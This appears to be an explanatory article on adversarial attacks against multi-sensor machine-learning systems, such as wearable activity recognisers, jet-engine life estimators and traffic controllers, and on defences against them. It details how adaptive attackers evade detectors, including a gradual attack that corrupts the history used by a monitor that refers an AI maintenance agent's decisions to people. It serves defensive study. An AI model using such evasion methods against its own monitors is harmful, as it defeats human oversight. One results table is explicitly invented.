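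When a tester tries several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends taking the best one for each input before averaging. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the windows, an attacker who picks the right one for each window always succeeds. An attacker with an exact copy of the model and a view of every channel can make that choice. An attacker at the ankle sensor who can't see the other sensors or the server's answers may not know which attack will work. For that attacker, the tester should report the result of a method chosen in advance as the main result and give the best-per-window figure as an upper limit.

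The results below are invented, for a hypothetical test in which ten people each recorded two sessions. In each of five rounds, data from five people is used to train the recogniser, three people supply the attacker's data and two are the victims, so everyone is a victim once. Each victim provides six separate ten-second windows of lying down from the second session. The attacker controls the ankle device, wants the recogniser to output "walking" and may change each reading by up to half its channel's standard deviation.

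| Invented test | "Walking" in 60 windows | Victims affected |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attack (57 windows correctly classified) | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Random noise of the same size | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Attacker sees the ankle channels, knows the model's design and has recordings of other people | 18 | 6 of 10 |
| The same, with an exact copy of the model | 30 | 8 of 10 |
| The same, with first-session recordings of the victim | 36 | 9 of 10 |
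| The same, with live readings from all three devices | 48 | 10 of 10 |
| Program check: all three devices, no budget | 60 | 10 of 10 |

Each attacker in the table has one advantage more than the attacker in the row above, so a reader can see what each advantage added. The rise from 30 to 36 is small enough to be chance. The table does not show that the recogniser is "50% secure", or that the wrist device is safe. For the attacker with an exact copy of the model but no recordings of the victim, it supports this sentence:

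"In tests on ten people, the attacker saw and controlled only the ankle device, and had an exact copy of the recogniser but no recordings of the wearer. By changing each ankle reading by at most half a standard deviation, the attacker made the recogniser output 'walking' in 30 of 60 separate ten-second windows of lying down. Random noise of the same size did so in one window."

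## Testing defences against attackers who know about them

The recogniser in the invented test had no defence. Once a defender adds one, a tester should try two kinds of attack: one prepared as if the defence didn't exist, and one by an adaptive attacker, who knows about it. In a November 2026 study described below, a detector that stopped every attack by an unaware attacker let through about half of the adaptive attacks. Many defences are also designed for an attacker with limited control, such as over one device out of three, and can fail completely when the attacker controls more.

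### Leaving out one device at a time

An attacker who controls only the ankle device can't influence what a model would output without that device. Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, use this fact to find false sensors. They built a version of the wearable recogniser that can ignore any chosen channels by setting them to zero and scaling up the rest to compensate. During training, they removed channels at random and penalised the model 20 times as heavily for missing the true activity as for including a wrong one. The model can therefore give two activities a high probability when the remaining channels can't separate them.

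The method runs the model with all three devices and notes every activity whose probability exceeds a threshold α. It then leaves out each device in turn and flags that device if the probability of a noted activity falls by more than β. Suppose the wearer is lying down, and false ankle readings give "walking" a probability of 0.90. The probability is 0.88 without the chest device, 0.85 without the wrist device, and 0.05 without the ankle device. With β = 0.1, the method flags only the ankle device.

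The researchers tested this on two people, with an attacker who held one device and knew the model. The method could catch more than 97% of successful attacks while raising a false alarm on no more than 6% of normal windows. A 6% rate is still high, because with a separate window every ten seconds it would produce about 520 false alarms a day.

Identifying the false device was harder than detecting the attack. The method flagged 92% of the false sensors, but only 72% of the sensors it flagged were false. When false chest readings turned "lying down" into "bending the knees", only 22% of the flagged sensors were false. The chest device has five of the 23 channels, also 22%, so the method probably flagged all three devices every time, which would not tell a defender which one to remove.

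### Getting round the comparison

The 2023 study argues that an attacker can't avoid this inconsistency, but its attacks targeted only the output with all three devices, and none was designed to keep the outputs consistent.

An adaptive attacker could evade the method by keeping the chosen activity's probability below α. The study counts an attack as successful if that probability exceeds 0.60, but in some tests the method examined only activities above 0.70. An attacker who aimed for 0.65 would succeed without triggering a comparison. The defender can close this gap by setting α no higher than the probability at which the system acts.

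A more stubborn problem is that the attacker can choose an output that the honest devices don't rule out. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, measure this with what they call criticality. For a group of sensors g and two activities i and j, it is

C_g(i, j) = the average probability of j, without g, when the true activity is i.

Without the ankle device, the average probability of "climbing stairs" was 0.91 for windows in which the wearer was walking. Without the wrist device, the average probability of "standing" was 0.99 for windows in which the wearer was raising their arms. The comparison is unlikely to detect an attacker who controls the wrist device and wants "standing" reported while the wearer raises their arms, because leaving out that device hardly lowers the probability of "standing".

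Kurniawan and colleagues propose that the defender decide which activities the system must tell apart and which sensors one attacker could compromise together, then add sensors until the criticality of those combinations is low. They haven't yet tested the resulting design against attacks. Because criticality is an average, a value of 0.02 could mean that the uncompromised devices can't tell the activities apart at all in one window out of 50, and an attacker able to recognise those windows could wait for them.

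The comparison also assumes that the attacker controls only one of the groups that the defender leaves out. If the attacker controls both the ankle and wrist devices, false wrist readings can keep supporting "walking" when the defender leaves out the ankle. The defender could leave out two devices at a time, but would then have to rely on the remaining one, which isn't enough for every activity.

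Some detectors compare parts of a recording instead of comparing sensors. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) describes one for energy forecasting that looks for disagreement between thinned-out copies of the same time series. The paper's adaptive attacker altered only 40% of the time steps so that some of the data stayed clean. But each altered step then needed a larger change, which lowered the detector's miss rate by 0.9 percentage points to 1.0%. The attacker didn't try to make the copies agree, which would have been a more direct way to evade the detector. The false-alarm rate was 5.8%, although the researchers had set the threshold for 1%.

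### Training a model to expect false readings

Removing random channels during training prepares a model for missing sensors but not for plausible false readings. Adversarial training addresses this by generating attacks and teaching the model to answer correctly despite them.

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested adversarial training on a neural network that estimates how many more cycles a simulated jet engine can run. The attacker makes small changes to the engine's sensor readings so that a healthy engine appears to need immediate maintenance. A fixed perturbation did this in 70.2% of healthy windows without a defence and 3.7% with adversarial training. An attacker who redesigned the changes for the retrained network succeeded in 48.5% of them. Adversarial training also raised the network's typical error on normal data from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles.

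*TimeGuard* (2026) applies robust training to poisoning, where some channels in the training data are already false. The attacker plants a pattern that later makes a forecasting model predict what the attacker wants. On a traffic dataset, the defence raised the forecasts' average distance from the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3. Against an adaptive attacker the distance was 30.6, so the defence still helped, but less. The defence worked channel by channel, and it failed when the researchers removed that feature. Training took 1.58 times as long, and the error on normal data rose from 17.6 to 18.0.

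A designer can also limit how much the fusion relies on each sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* found that attacks on the camera did more harm than attacks on the radar, partly because the systems filtered and weighted the radar data before combining it. It recommends estimating how reliable each sensor is while the system is running. As Xiao and colleagues point out, any such cross-checking assumes that some of the sensors have not been compromised. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) estimates how far to trust each of several platforms, such as vehicles that share what they detect, on the grounds that adaptive attackers will get round defences confined to one platform.

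### Repairing the readings before use

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a defence for traffic signals whose controllers rely on roadside sensors. It repairs the model's input without changing the model. A diffusion model, which turns noisy data into clean data in small steps, reconstructs the traffic at a junction from the corrupted readings, earlier readings and the previous signal phase. The controller then uses the reconstruction.

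The strongest attacker in the study can query the controller and see either its actions or its estimates of how well those actions will work, but has no access to parameters or gradients. One attack searches for small changes that alter the controller's choice as much as possible, and another searches for changes that lead to choices with low estimated value.

Both attacks are defined by the controller's response to the altered readings before they are repaired. The attacker therefore adapts to the controller but not to the defence. An attacker who could query the repair model and controller together might find changes that survive the repair.

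Li and colleagues also assume that a separate detector decides when to start the repair. In their experiments, they applied the repair to all attacked readings, so the results don't reflect a detector's misses and false alarms. If a real detector missed the attack, the repair would not start.

On average, travel times were 6.77% lower than with an earlier repair method under noise and attacks, and 12.75% lower when a quarter or half of the sensor data was missing. Individual results varied widely around these averages, as those for one controller on one road network in Jinan show.

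| Average travel time (seconds) | No defence | Earlier repair method | New repair method | Fixed timetable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack that lowers estimated value | 521 | 388 | 286 | 428 |
| Half the sensor data missing | 699 | 539 | 649 | 428 |

The last column is for signals that follow a fixed timetable and ignore the sensors, so attacks on sensors can't affect them. With half the data missing, the repaired system beat the timetable in nine of the study's 15 combinations of controller and traffic dataset from Jinan and Hangzhou. In the other six, drivers would have been better off if the city had used the timetable until someone fixed the sensors.

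### Voting with a proof

The defences described so far have been shown to work only in tests, and a better attack could overturn those results. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the inputs among several models. Each model trains on its own inputs, never sees the others, and casts one vote. If every model has one sensor, a false sensor can change only one vote. Changing a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up reduces the gap between them by two, so the result survives

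r = ⌊(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up)/2⌋

false sensors, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap counts as one smaller.

Suppose five sensors vote on whether a wearer is walking.

| Vote | Gap | False sensors it survives | Result with one more false sensor |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 to 3 |

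One false sensor can reverse a 3 to 2 vote, but it can only narrow a 4 to 1 vote to 3 to 2. A defender sees the votes only after any attack. If the defender receives a 4 to 1 vote and at most one sensor is false, the vote before any attack must have had the same winner.

The proof depends only on the number of falsified sensors, so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the models and can send any values. It also holds if the attacker falsified the same sensor throughout training, since that still affects only one vote. If two of the five sensors share a flaw, however, one break-in can reverse a 4 to 1 vote. The defender should then give both sensors to the same model, so that they share one vote.

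Proving that the answer won't change also doesn't show that it is right, because five sensors can agree on the wrong activity. With the three wearables, only a unanimous vote would survive one false device. Since the chest model recognised only 48% of standing windows, at most 48% of them could get a vote that is both correct and certified. Extra sensors would help only if each could recognise the activity fairly well alone.

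The loss of accuracy can be small when the inputs overlap a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd report little or none compared with earlier certified defences. On a weather dataset, the median prediction survived changes to four inputs, compared with one for the best earlier method.

### Proofs that count readings

Another family of certified defences classifies many random subsets of an input and takes the most common answer. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) applies this to images, using a few randomly chosen pixels each time. If an attacker alters only a few pixels, most subsets don't include them. For more than half of the handwritten digits tested, Levine and Feizi proved that altering any eight pixels wouldn't change the answer. In tests with real attacks, the median digit withstood changes to 31 pixels, though the defence reduced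 accuracy by about 2.3%. The 31-pixel figure isn't guaranteed, because the attacks may have been weaker than the best possible.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, extend the method to several kinds of sensor, with a separate limit for each. Sensor i supplies n_i readings, the defender samples k_i of them, and the attacker may alter up to r_i. The chance that a sample misses every altered reading is

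q = the product, over all sensors, of C(n_i − r_i, k_i)/C(n_i, k_i),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If p_A and p_B are the shares of samples that give the leading answer and the runner-up, the answer is certain to stay the same when

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q).

This leaves out small corrections for rounding, and in practice the defender has to estimate p_A and p_B from a limited number of samples.

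For example, suppose two sensors supply 500 readings each, the defender samples ten from each, and the attacker may alter five of each sensor's readings. Then q is about 0.82 and the gap must be at least 0.37, so a split of 70% to 30% is enough.

Suppose the attacker controls one sensor and can alter all 500 of its readings. Every sample contains altered readings, so q = 0 and the required gap is 2, which no vote can reach. A proof that counts readings can therefore be worthless against an attacker who breaks into a device. The defender should sample whole devices instead. With five sensors and samples of one, the formula gives the same result as before. A vote needs a gap of 0.4 to survive one false sensor. A 4 to 1 vote has a gap of 0.6, but a 3 to 2 vote has a gap of only 0.2.

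### Removing false sensors from a moving estimate

If enough sensors measure the same thing, a defender may be able to discard the false readings at each moment. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* tests this with 50 simulated sensors that track a vehicle. The simple version of the defence uses the readings it has already accepted to predict what an honest sensor should read. It rejects any sensor if the difference between its reading and the prediction falls outside a range that covers 99.9% of normal differences.

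An attacker unaware of the defence sent readings from other, randomly chosen journeys. Even when 40 of the 50 sensors sent these false readings, the estimate was as accurate, to three significant figures, as if the defender had known which sensors to ignore.

An adaptive attacker puts every false reading just inside the edge of the accepted range. To counter this, a second check limits how many sensors may report similar differences and discards the excess. The table gives the error in the estimate, in units of 0.00001 on a normalised scale.

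| Attack | False sensors known | Simple check | Both checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| Edge attack, 10 false sensors | 5.93 | 21.0 | 6.65 |
| Edge attack, 40 false sensors | 22.1 | 83.4 | 22.1 |

The edge attack is no longer the worst case once the second check is in place, because an attacker who knows about both checks can spread the false readings among the most damaging values that still have room. With stricter settings, the defence kept the error from this stronger attack, with 40 false sensors, to about twice what it would be if the defender knew which sensors were false. Those settings also increased the error by up to 80% when there was no attack, compared with about 1% for protection against the edge attack.

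The attacker in the table increased the error even when the defender knew which sensors to ignore, from 5.03 with 40 false sensors chosen at random to 22.1 when the attacker chose them. The attacker took over the sensors whose honest readings would have offset the attack, leaving ten honest sensors that all erred in the direction of the attack. To do this, the attacker must see all the honest readings and be able to switch sensors at every step. An attacker limited to the same 40 sensors throughout would be weaker.

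This defence can work even when most of the sensors are false because it also uses a prediction based on earlier readings. That prediction must be accurate, so the defence needs correct readings to start from. False readings that the defence misses can gradually corrupt later predictions. In a test with 40 false sensors that always pushed in the same direction, the error rose by half between step 150 and step 70,000, which takes only 70 seconds to reach at a thousand readings a second.

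### Using the way machines wear out

Arunkumar and colleagues designed their own defence for the jet engines, where an AI agent orders maintenance using estimates of each engine's remaining life. Remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The defence is a monitor that compares each new estimate with the last 30 it accepted for the same engine, and refers the decision to a person if the change is implausible. They compared it with other defences, first against a fixed attack and then against an attacker who knew each defence and its threshold.

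| Defence | Normal windows referred to a person | False maintenance orders, fixed attack | False maintenance orders, adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Adversarial training | Not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Refer uncertain estimates | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Statistical outlier detector | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Wear monitor | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The last two columns give the share of healthy windows in which the attack worked. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have chosen the outlier detector, which failed about half the time against the adaptive attacker. Its threshold limits how unusual the readings look but not how far the estimate can move, whereas the wear monitor limits the estimate directly.

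The 4.6% applies to an attacker who has one window and faces a history of honest estimates. An attacker who keeps going can lower the estimate gradually, because each accepted estimate becomes part of the history and allows the next to be lower still. This attacker succeeded in 63.8% of healthy windows, and the monitor never caught the attack before the first false order. The 63.8% is an upper limit, because the researchers let the attacker choose any estimate within reach of the permitted changes.

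Persistence helped the engine attacker more than it helped the one who attacked the 50 vehicle sensors. Ten of the vehicle sensors were honest at every step, and their readings kept pulling the estimate back. The engine attacker could alter every reading that the network used, and was also rewriting the history that was the monitor's only basis for comparison.

Resetting the history during a human inspection every 25 cycles reduced the attacker's success rate to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5%, slightly higher than with no inspections, because the older reference no longer matched the engine's condition.

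Making the monitor more sensitive helped only a little. In a version with a five-window history, raising the limit on referrals from 5% to 20% of normal windows reduced the persistent attacker's success rate from 86.8% to 77.5%. The added cost of referrals rose from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision, assuming each referral takes $45 of staff time.

### Attackers who want the alarm to sound

Some attackers may prefer to trigger the defence. Arunkumar and colleagues designed a perturbation to do this, and the monitor referred 96.1% of decisions to a person. The agent ordered no wrong maintenance, but it also did almost no useful work. At the assumed rate, the referrals cost $43 per decision. The attack is easy to notice because the normal referral rate is much lower, but noticing it doesn't get the agent working again. A cap on referrals would protect the staff's time, but the operator would then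 need a rule for decisions above the cap.

Voting has a similar weakness if the system acts only when one false vote could not have changed the result. With five sensors, an attacker who controls one can turn an honest vote of 4 to 1 into 3 to 2, which forces the system to wait. The attacker can force this wait unless the honest vote is unanimous.

How much an attacker gains depends on how the defender responds. If the defender removes only the false ankle device, the attack achieves no more than switching that device off would have. The attacker gains more if the method also flags honest devices, or if one false device shuts down the whole system.

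It also depends on what the system can fall back on. A traffic controller can return to a fixed timetable, which in the Jinan example raises the average journey time from 286 seconds to 428. The maintenance agent falls back on people, and an attacker who triggers enough alarms can use up their time as well.
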